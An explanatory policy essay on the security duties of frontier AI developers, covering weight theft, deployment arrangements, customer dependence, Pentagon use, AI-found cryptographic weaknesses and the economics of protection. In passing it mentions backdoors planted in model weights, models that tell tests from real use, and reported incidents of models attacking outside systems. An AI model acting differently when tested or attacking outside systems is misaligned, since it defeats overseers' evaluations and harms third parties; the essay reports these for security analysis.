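# Security obligations of frontier AI developers whose products companies, armed forces and states depend on

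## What frontier AI developers sell, and what security is expected of ordinary software

Frontier AI developers are companies that train artificial intelligence models that are among the most capable of their time. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI are the best known. Businesses, government departments and armed forces pay to use these models to write software, analyse documents and answer enquiries, and increasingly to carry out whole tasks with little supervision. A developer's security obligations are its duties to protect the models, the service that runs them and the customers' data from people who would copy, alter or interrupt them. Every software company has many of these duties. Others arise from the nature of the product, including what a model consists of and where copies of it are kept after a sale.

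The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a model as a network of simple processing units with connections of different strengths between them. Each strength is a number, called a weight. During training, an algorithm runs a vast number of examples through the network and adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. The first stage alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav, who co-wrote a study for the research organisation RAND, call the result "just a very, very long series of numbers" in SecurityWeek's *AI Weights*. Copying that series costs little, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model.

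A model is closed if its developer keeps the weights private and sells only the use of them, and open-weight if anyone may download the weights. Nobody needs to steal an open-weight model, but someone can still tamper with a copy. Bengio and colleagues also distinguish a model from the system around it. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content filters. Filters that block dangerous requests are separate software, so a thief who takes only the weights gets the model without them.

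### Who holds the weights, the data and the logs

Developers sell closed models in four main ways, which differ in who holds the weights, the customer's prompts, the model's answers and the usage logs.

| Way of selling | Weights | Prompts and answers | Logs of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription to a finished product | Developer | Developer, often for a period that the customer can set | Developer, with some records open to the customer's administrators |
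| Interface for programmers (API) | Developer | Developer, for a limited period, and the customer's own software | Developer and customer |
| Cloud provider | Developer and cloud provider | Cloud provider, if anyone keeps them, and the customer | Cloud provider and customer |
| Isolated network | Developer, with a further copy inside the network | Customer or its contractor | Customer or its contractor |

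With a subscription or an API (a channel through which a customer's own program sends text to the model and receives text back), the weights stay on computers that the developer controls, and the customer's data goes to those computers. OpenAI states in its documentation for programmers that it does not train on API data unless the customer opts in, and that it keeps logs for up to 30 days by default to detect abuse. A customer can apply for an arrangement called Zero Data Retention, but even then some features store content until the customer deletes it, and OpenAI keeps any image that its scanner flags as possible child abuse material. OpenAI also reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for the arrangement on written notice. Separate administrative records show who added a user or created an access key, for example. According to OpenAI's *Admin and Audit Logs API for the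 API Platform*, these records exist whether or not the company retains any prompts. A customer investigating an intrusion would want both the API logs and the administrative records, but its own privacy settings may have left it with only the latter.

When a developer sells a model through a cloud provider, the customer deals with a second company. Amazon Web Services (AWS), for example, sells other companies' models through its Bedrock service. According to AWS's *Data protection*, Amazon copies the developer's software into accounts run by Amazon's staff, and the developer has no access to those accounts, the logs or the customers' prompts. The developer can still set conditions. Anthropic requires human review for Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, so customers can normally use these models only after agreeing that Amazon may keep their prompts and answers and have people review them, according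 to AWS's *Data retention*. Amazon keeps all traffic to the two models for up to 30 days, with a temporary exemption for some customers, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

Such terms can change quickly. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported in June that customers had to use a setting that let Amazon send their prompts to Anthropic. Amazon now describes that setting as a legacy one and says it shares no content with developers. A bank that last assessed the service in June would have the wrong company recorded as the holder of its data.

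Customers with secret work may want to run the model on a network cut off from the internet, which means the weights must be moved there. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), an American nuclear weapons laboratory, announced in August 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model was running on its Venado supercomputer, on a classified network. An OpenAI representative, accompanied by armed security, brought the weights to Los Alamos in locked metal briefcases, according to an article quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*.

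A developer may lose control of a model once a copy is inside a customer's systems. American defence agencies have used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model for national security work, through the platforms of partner companies. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a monitor there records risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic cannot see them. Nor can it directly see how the Department of War (the government's current name for the Department of Defense) uses the model, and it has no technical means of enforcing its usage policy. Axios reported in *Anthropic* (2026) that the company had told an appeals court in April that it had no "kill switch" either. The government had earlier argued that Anthropic kept access to the model, but it has since backed away from that claim, and the district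 court treated the lack of access as undisputed.

The case concerned the department's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, a finding that a supplier endangers national security systems. The court ruled the designation unlawful in August 2026 but left the department free to choose its suppliers. Two weeks later, the department was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

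Developers sometimes remain involved in classified use of their products. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes a deployment that runs only in the cloud, with OpenAI operating the safety software and its security-cleared employees "in the loop". This is the seller's own description of its contract, but it shows that buyers cannot infer from the word "classified" who holds what, and have to ask for each deployment.

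### The ordinary baseline

Security specialists divide security into confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read or copy something, and an intruder who copies a model's weights breaches it. Integrity means that nobody changes a system without authority. If someone alters the weights of a model that helps to run a factory, production may go wrong while the software appears to work normally. A subtler attacker might plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Availability means that the system works when people need it. A retailer whose customer-service chatbot runs on a developer's API loses the chatbot whenever the API fails. Improving one of the three can weaken another. A copy of a model inside a ministry's own network keeps running when the developer's servers go down, but it is also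 another copy that a thief could take.

A company that buys business software expects its vendor to attend to all three, and over some decades the measures it expects have become fairly standard. The vendor reviews designs and code for weaknesses, tests the product before release and keeps track of the outside components in it. When someone finds a flaw, the vendor issues a patch, which for hosted software reaches every customer at once. Staff get only the access that their jobs require, and log in with more than a password. The buyer is responsible for some of the work too. Under what AWS calls "shared responsibility", Amazon protects the infrastructure, while the customer manages its own accounts, permissions and security settings. AI developers describe their own practice in similar terms. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* refers to security from the design stage,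 layered controls, encryption of stored and transmitted data, and keys that enterprise customers can hold themselves.

Buyers cannot inspect all this, so they rely on outside examiners. For a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant examines a vendor's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a given date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. Certification under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, means that an auditor found a working system for identifying risks, choosing controls and reviewing them. A vendor without either will struggle to sell to a large company, but neither specifies which attackers a vendor must be able to stop. The vendor largely decides which systems are examined and which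 risks deserve which controls, so a clean report is good evidence that the vendor does what it claims but weak evidence about whom it could keep out. RAND's five-step scale instead rates the protection of model weights by the strongest attacker it is likely to stop.

Breach notification rules and liability terms apply after a security failure. European data protection law requires an organisation to report a personal data breach to the regulator within 72 hours where feasible, unless harm to individuals is unlikely. The organisation's suppliers must alert it to a breach without undue delay. Every American state also has a breach notification law. These laws protect personal data, so a theft of model weights that exposed nobody's records would not necessarily trigger them. Commercial contracts often require the vendor to notify the customer of a wider range of incidents. They also usually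 cap the vendor's liability, commonly at the previous twelve months' fees, sometimes with a higher limit for data breaches, and they exclude indirect losses such as lost profits.

The package is based on the assumption that attackers are criminals who want money and will move on to an easier target if the work gets too hard. That is reasonable for most vendors most of the time, and a payroll company that tried to hold off a foreign intelligence service would price itself out of its market. But the assumption has been wrong before, even for ordinary software. In the SolarWinds intrusion, discovered in 2020, Russian intelligence hid malicious code in updates to a widely used network-management program and used it to gain access to several American government departments.

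The package also assumes that the damage can be repaired. The vendor finds the intrusion, cancels the stolen passwords, restores the data from a backup and issues a patch, and compensation covers some of the remaining loss. A liability cap of one year's fees makes sense only if the customer can absorb or insure against the worst likely loss.

### Four technical differences

A frontier model fits this picture badly in some respects, beginning with theft. A developer cannot recall or patch a stolen copy of the weights. Leaked medical records cannot be recalled either, but whoever holds a leaked model can also run and modify it for as long as it remains useful. A capable intruder could copy the weights without altering the original, as SecurityWeek notes, so the developer might never know. If Anthropic cannot see or switch off the copy of Claude Gov that a lawful customer runs under contract,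 it would have no more control over a stolen one.

Models are also harder to check than ordinary programs. An engineer can read an ordinary program line by line and work out, with effort, what it will do. A model's behaviour comes from training data rather than written instructions, and reading its billions of weights does not reveal how it will respond to a given request. All such models share this problem, and the court noted the government's concession that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that openness improves security, and TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* notes that defence users can inspect and modify the internal structure of open models. This access helps with testing and adaptation, but it does not turn the weights into readable code.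 Developers therefore test behaviour from outside, and Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes a good result harder to trust.

Customers can copy some of a model's abilities through ordinary use, by collecting its answers and training another model on them. This technique is called distillation, and some researchers have used it to improve already capable models with as few as 1,000 examples. Customers do not need to break in to get the answers, because the developer sells them. Ordinary software is different in this respect, since producing a million invoices with an accounting program brings a customer no closer to having the program itself.

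Finally, agents act with the customer's permissions. An agent is a model that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a memory and control of a computer. To be useful, it needs access to the customer's files, mailbox or code, and it can do anything that access allows, including things nobody asked for. Conventional access control limits what a program can reach, but it was easier to rely on when the program's range of actions was fixed in advance.

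### Where an obligation comes from

People who say that a developer "must" protect its models may mean a legal duty or a contractual one. A legal duty, such as the 72-hour breach notice, comes from a statute, a regulation or a court's rulings, and a regulator or a judge can enforce it whether or not the developer agreed to it. A contractual duty binds only the parties and covers only what the contract says, and the usual remedy is money, up to the contract's cap. There may be no law that imposes the same duty. The court described Anthropic's ban on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans as "a purely contractual limit" when applied to the Department of War.

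A voluntary commitment is a promise that a company publishes about itself and can usually rewrite. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of frontier models in 2025, and most such measures remained voluntary in early 2026. RAND (2024) likewise offers its security benchmarks as guidelines rather than requirements. A commitment gains legal force if a customer writes it into a contract or a legislature adopts it, as legislatures in a few jurisdictions have begun to do. In the United States, a company that misdescribes its security to customers may also face action for deception.

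A moral argument that a developer ought to do something rests on the harm others would otherwise suffer and requires no document. It can be sound even if no court would act on it. Someone who claims that a developer must be able to withstand a foreign intelligence service may mean any of these. Which one they mean determines who, if anyone, can do something when the developer falls short.

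## Measuring how far companies, armed forces and states depend on a developer

An assessor can estimate what is at stake in a developer's security by asking what an attacker would gain from copying the model, altering it, stopping it, or reading what customers send it. Copying and reading both breach confidentiality, but they need to be assessed separately because they harm different people. A thief who copies the weights can use the model against anyone, while a spy who reads a bank's prompts learns about that bank.

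The answers differ from customer to customer, so the assessor should ask the questions separately for each important customer group and score each answer from 0 to 3.

- 0: the attacker gains nothing worth having.
- 1: the customer suffers a loss it can absorb.
- 2: the customer, or the people it serves, suffer serious harm that someone can put right.
- 3: nobody can put the harm right, or it spreads well beyond the customer and the people it serves.

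The scores measure what an attacker would gain and others would lose, not how easy the attack would be. Assessors should not average them, because an attacker can target the worst case. The scale is crude, and two careful assessors may differ by a point, but they have to write down their reasons when they use it.

### Use and dependence

A customer depends on a model if stopping a process that uses it would cause serious harm before the customer could get a tested replacement running. Heavy use alone does not make a customer dependent. A marketing team that drafts text with ChatGPT can move to a rival the same afternoon, but a company whose agent issues refunds through a dozen internal systems has to rebuild the connections, set new permissions and test everything again. The replacement can also be people, if the company still employs them and they remember how to do the work.

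The Pentagon's break with Anthropic is a rare indication of how long switching takes. The supply-chain designation came in March 2026, and the target for moving classified work elsewhere is October, about seven months later. Vincent describes that migration as fast-tracked, and the Pentagon had ample money and rival suppliers eager to help. The lawsuit over the designation may account for some of the delay. Even so, a hospital group that expects to change models in a week should have to show that it has tested the switch.

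The time a tool saves is another clue to how far its users depend on it. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* reports that an agent built alongside soldiers of the Army's 101st Airborne Division cut one cybersecurity task from 100 hours to 15. Without the agent, the task would take 85 more hours each time. The unit could probably manage that while it still knew the old procedure and had the staff for it. Once a unit plans its staffing around 15 hours, the time saved shows how much it would lose without the agent.

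### Businesses

Revenue is a poor measure of how far businesses depend on a developer, because it doesn't show what would happen to them if the service stopped. A bank may spend millions on a chatbot that its staff could do without, and only a few thousand on an agent that it needs to screen payments. Private developers also often quote a run rate, a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve, which no auditor has checked. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* notes that Anthropic recently went public, so it has to publish audited accounts, which are better evidence of what customers paid.

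Surveys of how many firms use AI have a similar fault, since they count a firm where one team is trying out a chatbot the same as one that has rebuilt its claims department around agents. An assessor learns more from the number of agents that can change records, move money or run code without a person's approval. An attacker who altered the model could act directly through those agents, whereas an employee would still have to act on a chatbot's bad advice.

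Prices give some idea of what customers think they would lose by switching. According to R&D World (2026), OpenAI charged $30 per million output tokens (fragments of words) for GPT-5.5 in June 2026, while DeepSeek's V4-Pro, a Chinese model with open weights, cost about $0.87. A customer that pays more than thirty times as much presumably values something the cheaper model lacks. That may be ability or legal acceptability, since several American states and agencies restrict DeepSeek.

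Market concentration matters because customers may all need to switch at once. One bank can move to a rival developer in a day if the rival has spare computers. If a developer with a large market share fails, thousands of customers will compete for its rivals' spare computers. Market shares can also make customers look less exposed than they are. A company that buys models from two developers through one cloud provider appears to have two suppliers, but an outage at the cloud provider could cut it off from both.

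Businesses may also send a developer more data than they realise. According to MeriTalk, Brandon Dixon of the security company Ent described how human resources staff at a hospitality company uploaded sensitive records through WhatsApp after the app added Meta's AI. An assessor who relied on the hospitality company's list of AI suppliers could easily have missed these uploads.

### Governments and armed forces

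American civilian agencies have taken up AI quickly, though most of the figures come from the seller. Anthropic says that around 500 federal, state and local government organisations use Claude, and that weekly users of its government version have increased about eightfold since February 2026. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* (2026) notes that nobody has independently verified these figures. Without the starting number, readers also can't tell how many users the eightfold rise represents. Under an agreement announced in October, agencies get 40% off, with no minimum spend. Anthropic estimates that this could save the government $1 billion. If the whole saving comes from the discount, the company expects about $1.5 billion in sales, over a period that the article does not give.

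Anthropic's examples are more useful for judging dependence. In a pilot with 34 software developers in Utah's state agencies, about 24 (71%) reported saving at least 20 hours over four weeks. Those developers could return to their old methods without much trouble. Anthropic also says that a state government team used Claude to respond to a ransomware attack in eight minutes instead of the usual two to three days. A team that came to rely on that speed would be badly exposed if an attacker disabled the model first.

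Military use has grown from trial contracts to general access in little more than a year. In July 2025 the Pentagon chose Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI workflows for national security missions (Albon, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, 2025). Each contract allowed the department to spend up to $200 million. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies for its classified networks, but Noury (2026), in *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals*, could get no answer about the financial terms. Edwards (2026), in *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment*, adds Oracle as the eighth.

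| Network | Suppliers | Stated work |
|---|---|---|
| GenAI.mil, for sensitive but unclassified data (Impact Level 5) | Google's Gemini since December 2025; OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok since August 2026 | Planning, policy, logistics and administration |
| Classified networks (Impact Levels 6 and 7) | Agreements of May 2026 with Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX | Combining data, following events and supporting decisions in operations |

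The agreements for classified networks do not show which models soldiers now use there, or how much they use them. Some of the eight companies train frontier models, while others mainly supply chips or cloud computing. Anthropic is not one of the eight, and an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of the company in September, according to Business Today.

The numbers for the unclassified platform, GenAI.mil, are clearer, but sources describe them differently. *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) reports growth from 80,000 users at launch to 1.5 million "daily users" six months later. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) gives the same total without the word "daily", and *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) reports almost 1.7 million in July. More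 than 3 million people are eligible, and it is very unlikely that half of them log in every day, so the figure more likely counts everyone who has used the platform.

Most of the reported work on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's enterprise AI portal, is clerical. Staff use ChatGPT for tasks such as filling in travel forms (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). The platform offers three model families, so staff can try another if one fails, and officials say they want to avoid being locked in to a single vendor. On this evidence, the Pentagon uses GenAI.mil widely but could lose any one of its models without much harm.

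Logistics could become a more serious dependence. The Defense Logistics Agency, which supports $55 billion to $60 billion of supply-chain activity a year, is preparing its data so that AI can predict shortages, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026). Some weapon parts take two to five years to procure and deliver. If an attacker altered a forecasting model so that it slightly underestimated demand for one of those parts, the shortage might appear years later, when it could not be fixed quickly.

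A spy might also want to read logistics prompts that contain no secrets. Garrett Lee, who sells security products to governments for Broadcom, gave a hypothetical example at the event that MeriTalk covered in November. An organisation gives an AI system its maintenance schedules, equipment records, supply data and deployment plans, each properly protected. Someone then asks which units will struggle over the next 60 days. The answer is an assessment of military weakness that none of the documents contained, and anyone who can read the model's output gets it without doing the analysis.

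The Pentagon's requirements can also affect how useful a stolen copy of a model is. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the military wanted an OpenAI tool with "minimal refusal rates", citing records that The Intercept, a news site, obtained through a lawsuit. If a developer meets such a request by changing the weights, a thief who copies them has fewer safeguards to remove, but loosening only the separate filters makes the theft no worse.

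### Capabilities that make a model a state asset

A government may care about the theft of a model even if none of its departments uses it. The clearest reason so far is that a model can be very good at finding software flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos to approved partners because of this ability. Mozilla used it to fix 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found, according to R&D World. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of high or critical severity, and its team considered the false-alarm rate better than that of human testers. Across about 50 partners, Mythos flagged more than 10,000 serious flaws previously unknown to the software's makers. It could also chain flaws together and write working attacks.

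These counts come from companies searching their own software, often with access to the source code and the engineers. They do not measure how often the model could break into a defended network from outside, which only a controlled test could show. They are still strong evidence of the value of a stolen copy of the model, because a thief could search the same browsers and operating systems without disclosing what they found.

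The American government has begun to single out models by their cyber capability. An order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 asks developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and a classified benchmark of cyber capability determines which models the order covers, so outsiders cannot check whether a given model is covered.

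The median gap between a leading developer's model releases was 49 days in 2026, down from about 170 in 2023, according to a tracker cited by R&D World. A stolen model therefore soon loses much of its commercial value, but it remains just as good at finding software flaws, and hospitals and power companies may run the same software for years. Rivals also try to obtain these abilities without stealing weights. In September, the FBI, CISA (the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) and the NSA (the American signals intelligence agency) warned of "industrial-scale" distillation by Chinese companies (NSA, 2026).

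### The December 2026 statements on encryption

In late 2026, AI companies' models began to find weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption as well as in software. On 30 November, Anthropic published research in which unreleased Claude models found a new theoretical attack on the mathematical problems behind two post-quantum encryption standards. Such standards are designed to withstand quantum computers, which may one day break much of the encryption that now protects the internet. Independent cryptographers cited in *NSA urges immediate shift to safer, new encryption* (Sabin, 2026) said the attack would need far more computing power than existing attacks that are already impractical. Anthropic said the result lowered its long-term confidence in this kind of mathematics but did not affect present systems in practice.

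Two days later, on 2 December, the NSA said in a statement that "frontier SI companies" had privately disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in current use. (SI, for super intelligence, is the administration's term for AI.) The agency called these discoveries, together with quantum computing, "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". It said adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later, and urged the owners, operators and vendors of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods.

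The accompanying guidance tells operators to find and remove several encryption methods that the government has not approved for those networks, including some that many websites use. It allows larger versions of established methods, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap. Matishak and Martin (2026) point out in *Feds* that the guidance does not say anyone has broken the methods to be removed. The guidance does not change the post-quantum standards that Anthropic had studied.

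On the same day, the NSA signed a calmer joint statement with CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. This statement also confirmed the disclosures, but the three agencies concluded, after consulting the companies, that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". They named finance, energy, healthcare, communications and technology as critical sectors and called for faster upgrades. They also expected cybercriminals and hostile states to obtain similar capabilities, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). Neither statement named the companies or the affected methods.

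Reuters reporters said in *US tech firms urge shift to advanced encryption 'as soon as possible'* that they could not reconcile the joint statement with the NSA's own. Steve Povolny, of the security company Exabeam, argued in ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* that the two address different questions. The joint statement concerns whether attackers can break well-built encryption widely today. The NSA's own statement concerns secrets that have to last, which an enemy can record now and read in ten years. This reading is more convincing, since a threat can be significant without being immediate or widespread. But it does not explain why the NSA released both statements on the same day without connecting them, which caused confusion. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, wrote that he had been briefed and that it was "a big deal", while experts interviewed by Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity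 experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

A few days later OpenAI and Anthropic gave a partial explanation in a joint statement. Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses had nothing to do with Anthropic's published papers, did not affect the post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies would not publish their methods, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the findings are. But both said they would migrate their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned, and their willingness to rush such expensive work suggests they take the findings seriously.

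The episode makes two of the four questions more important for an assessor. A thief who copied one of those unreleased models might be able to rediscover the weaknesses, and the companies say they have tightened security around their most capable models. Philip Reiner, of the Institute for Security and Technology, told CBS News that AI companies should secure their models "like the national security assets they've become". The question about reading must now also cover traffic that an enemy records in transit today and might read later, because a patient's history will still be private in 2040.

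### A worked example

Larkfield is a fictional developer with one closed model, which can find unknown software flaws and write working attacks. It has three groups of customers. Thirty banks use the model through an API to run agents that investigate disputed card payments and can issue small refunds. A hundred and twenty hospitals use it through a cloud provider to sort referrals by urgency. A defence ministry runs a copy on an isolated network to forecast its need for spare parts, and its staff also use the ordinary API for unclassified work.

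| What the attacker does | Banks | Hospitals | Defence ministry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the model | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Alters the model | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Stops the model | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Reads what customers send | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Copying scores 3 throughout because all the customers use the same weights, and anyone who stole them could attack software that people use everywhere. The ministry's isolated copy gives a thief another place to steal the weights from, but it does not make the theft more valuable.

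An altered model might approve fraudulent refunds. The banks would lose money but could recover, because they cap each refund and check the totals every night. In a hospital, a backdoor that marked certain urgent referrals as routine could kill patients before anyone noticed a pattern. The ministry might not discover a false forecast until a part was missing, and it would then have to wait years for the next one.

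Stopping the model would barely disrupt the banks, because a disputed payment can wait three days and they can switch to a second supplier within one day. A typical hospital receives 400 referrals a day, and its remaining staff can sort 200 by hand. Testing a replacement takes three weeks, by which time 4,200 referrals would be waiting, some urgent. The ministry's copy would keep running if Larkfield's servers failed. If the ministry had to give up the model altogether, its planners could manage with spreadsheets for a month, but a replacement might take as long as the Pentagon's.

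A spy who read the banks' prompts would get account details and card numbers, which the banks can change. Nobody can make a leaked medical history secret again. The ministry's forecasts stay on its own network, but its unclassified questions could reveal which units are short of equipment. That would be serious for a few months, until the shortages changed.

The hospitals have the highest scores on every question, but they bring in only a tenth of Larkfield's revenue, so ranking customers by what they pay would put them last. The scores can also change without Larkfield doing anything. If a bank dismissed the staff who handle disputes and dropped its second supplier to save money, its score for stopping the model would rise from 1 to 2, and Larkfield might not hear about it.

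## Why dependence creates duties beyond ordinary software security

If an intruder altered Larkfield's model and a hospital's urgent patients waited too long, the hospital might recover a year's fees under its contract, but the patients have no contract with Larkfield. The argument for duties beyond those of an ordinary software vendor is that much of the loss from a breach falls on people outside the contract, some of it is irreversible, customers cannot inspect the protections they pay for, and few suppliers can replace one that fails. A developer that chooses its security for its own profit will therefore provide too little. This is a moral argument, but legislators need the same reasoning to justify a legal duty.

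### The four premises

People protect a system less carefully when others suffer from its failure. Moore (2010), in *The Economics of Cybersecurity*, gives the example of electricity companies that moved their control systems onto ordinary internet technology because it was cheaper. The companies kept the savings, but society suffers most from a blackout. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) applies this reasoning to companies that use AI. An intruder who takes over an agent with access to many systems can harm the company's customers, its partners and critical infrastructure, so the company's own estimate of the risk is too low. Competition can make this worse, because a company may adopt a more capable model to keep up with rivals when a less capable one would otherwise have served it better.

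The developer is often further from the harm than its customer is. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), a mathematical model of safety spending, assumes that the developer loses no reputation and pays no damages when, say, a travel agency's chatbot gives bad legal advice. That may be roughly right for the chatbot, but a developer whose weights were stolen would lose its main asset, so developers already have commercial reasons to guard them. The premise requires only that outsiders would lose much more, and that they could not have paid for better protection in advance. A bank can negotiate a higher liability cap, but a hospital that never bought anything from Larkfield has no chance to do so before a criminal attacks it with a stolen copy of the model.

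Once a model's weights are stolen, nobody can take the copy back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that a thief would be free of the legal and commercial pressures that lead developers to deploy their models safely. Compensation works for losses that money can repair, so a permanent loss is a reason to prevent the breach. The harm may still fade as other models catch up with the stolen one and software companies fix the flaws it could find. As of December 2025, nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights, so there is no record from which to estimate the harm.

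Customers cannot inspect the protections, which creates what economists call a market for lemons. In Moore's version, a town has 50 good used cars worth $2,000 each and 50 bad ones worth $1,000. Buyers cannot tell them apart, so they offer the average, $1,500. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, and the price falls towards $1,000. Software buyers likewise won't pay extra for security they cannot see, so vendors lose interest in providing it. A defence ministry can send inspectors, but most hospitals cannot. Moore concludes only that poor information means society probably buys the wrong defences, not necessarily too few. The lack of information therefore does not prove underspending, but it explains why customers fail to correct it.

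Even members of Congress have trouble getting information about AI companies' security. At the end of September 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to gain access to their model weights, and for details of their defences. He wrote that a country's security and economic prospects had never depended so heavily on the cybersecurity of a handful of companies, as Alper reported for Reuters in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*. He warned that theft of the weights by China could wipe out the American lead, and that theft by a hostile group could endanger humanity. The letters only request the information, and the companies did not immediately comment. Other House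 Democrats had complained that summer that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had released the logs of incidents in which their models attacked outside systems, according to The Next Web.

The scarcity of replacements matters because customers who cannot leave a developer cannot punish it for poor security. The Pentagon expected to need about seven months to move its classified work off Anthropic. Open-weight models could widen the choice, but the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that no American open-weight model competes with the Chinese ones on price and performance. The argument is weaker for customers who can switch easily, such as a marketing team that uses AI to draft text.

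### What pays for the company and what pays for everyone

A calculation with invented figures shows how the gap arises. Suppose that Larkfield, with only basic protections, has a 20% chance each year of having its weights stolen. A theft would cost Larkfield $1 billion in lost sales and repairs, and would cost everyone, including Larkfield, $10 billion in total. Larkfield can add four protections, in order.

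| Protection | Yearly cost | Yearly chance of theft | Expected saving for Larkfield | Expected saving for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tighter access and monitoring | $20 million | Falls from 20% to 10% | $100 million | $1 billion |
| Hardened storage for the weights | $60 million | Falls from 10% to 6% | $40 million | $400 million |
| Vetted staff and an isolated development network | $150 million | Falls from 6% to 3% | $30 million | $300 million |
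| Custom hardware and guarded sites | $400 million | Falls from 3% to 2% | $10 million | $100 million |

Each saving is the fall in the chance of theft multiplied by the loss. Tighter access cuts the chance by ten percentage points, which on a $1 billion loss saves $100 million. That is well above the $20 million cost, so Larkfield buys it without being told to. It stops there because hardened storage would cost $60 million and save the company only $40 million. If Larkfield counted everyone's losses, it would also buy the storage, the vetting and the isolated network, and would spend $230 million a year instead of $20 million. The extra spending would lower the chance of at least one theft over ten years from 65% to 26%.

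The argument justifies only protections that save more than they cost. The custom hardware and guarded sites fail that test even when all losses count, and would be worth buying only if a theft cost society more than $40 billion. The gap would also disappear if a theft cost Larkfield itself $6 billion, because the company would then buy the first three protections for its own sake. Someone who thinks developers already spend enough can therefore argue either that developers' own losses would be very large or that the losses to others would be small.

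The table also ignores how thieves react to protections, treating the chance of theft as a fixed number that each one lowers. So does the standard model of security spending, by Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, which implies that in a wide range of cases a company should spend no more than about 37% of its expected loss. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who weighs costs against gains, and finds that a defender may sensibly spend as much as the whole potential loss. The best level of spending can then jump from nothing to a large amount. Hardened storage alone might achieve little if a thief could bribe an engineer instead, but combining it with staff vetting might deter the thief from trying. An assessor should therefore judge protections as a package. A frontier developer can rely less on attackers giving up,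 because a foreign intelligence service may keep trying long after a criminal would have stopped.

### Four other industries

Legislators have met this problem before. In the United States, each of these industries has security duties that apply before anything goes wrong.

| Industry | Main duties | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| Defence contractors | Protect sensitive government information with a published set of controls; report intrusions within 72 hours; vet staff for classified work | The duties follow the government's information, but a developer's most dangerous possession is its own commercial product |
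| Banks | Admit government examiners; report serious incidents within 36 hours; hold capital against losses | Banks mostly lose money, which insurers and central banks can replace |
| Power companies | Meet mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid, with fines that can exceed $1 million a day for each violation | A stolen grid-control program is of little use elsewhere, and many utilities can recover security costs through regulated prices |
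| Nuclear operators | Hold a licence; vet staff; keep armed guards; withstand a threat that the regulator defines | Nuclear fuel is heavy and countable, while a thief can copy weights and leave the original in place |

Grid rules are the closest match for a developer whose customers cannot do without the service, and nuclear rules for one whose model would be dangerous in the wrong hands. Jason Ross Arnold (2025) argues in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* that frontier laboratories resemble private nuclear facilities or bioweapons laboratories more than drug companies. He would leave low-risk models almost unregulated. Developers of riskier ones would have to publish safety evaluations, and the state would enforce secrecy for the models' weights and new algorithms. For the riskiest models, he wants government-audited data centres, security clearances for staff, and a classification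 system that treats models and the methods for building them as state secrets.

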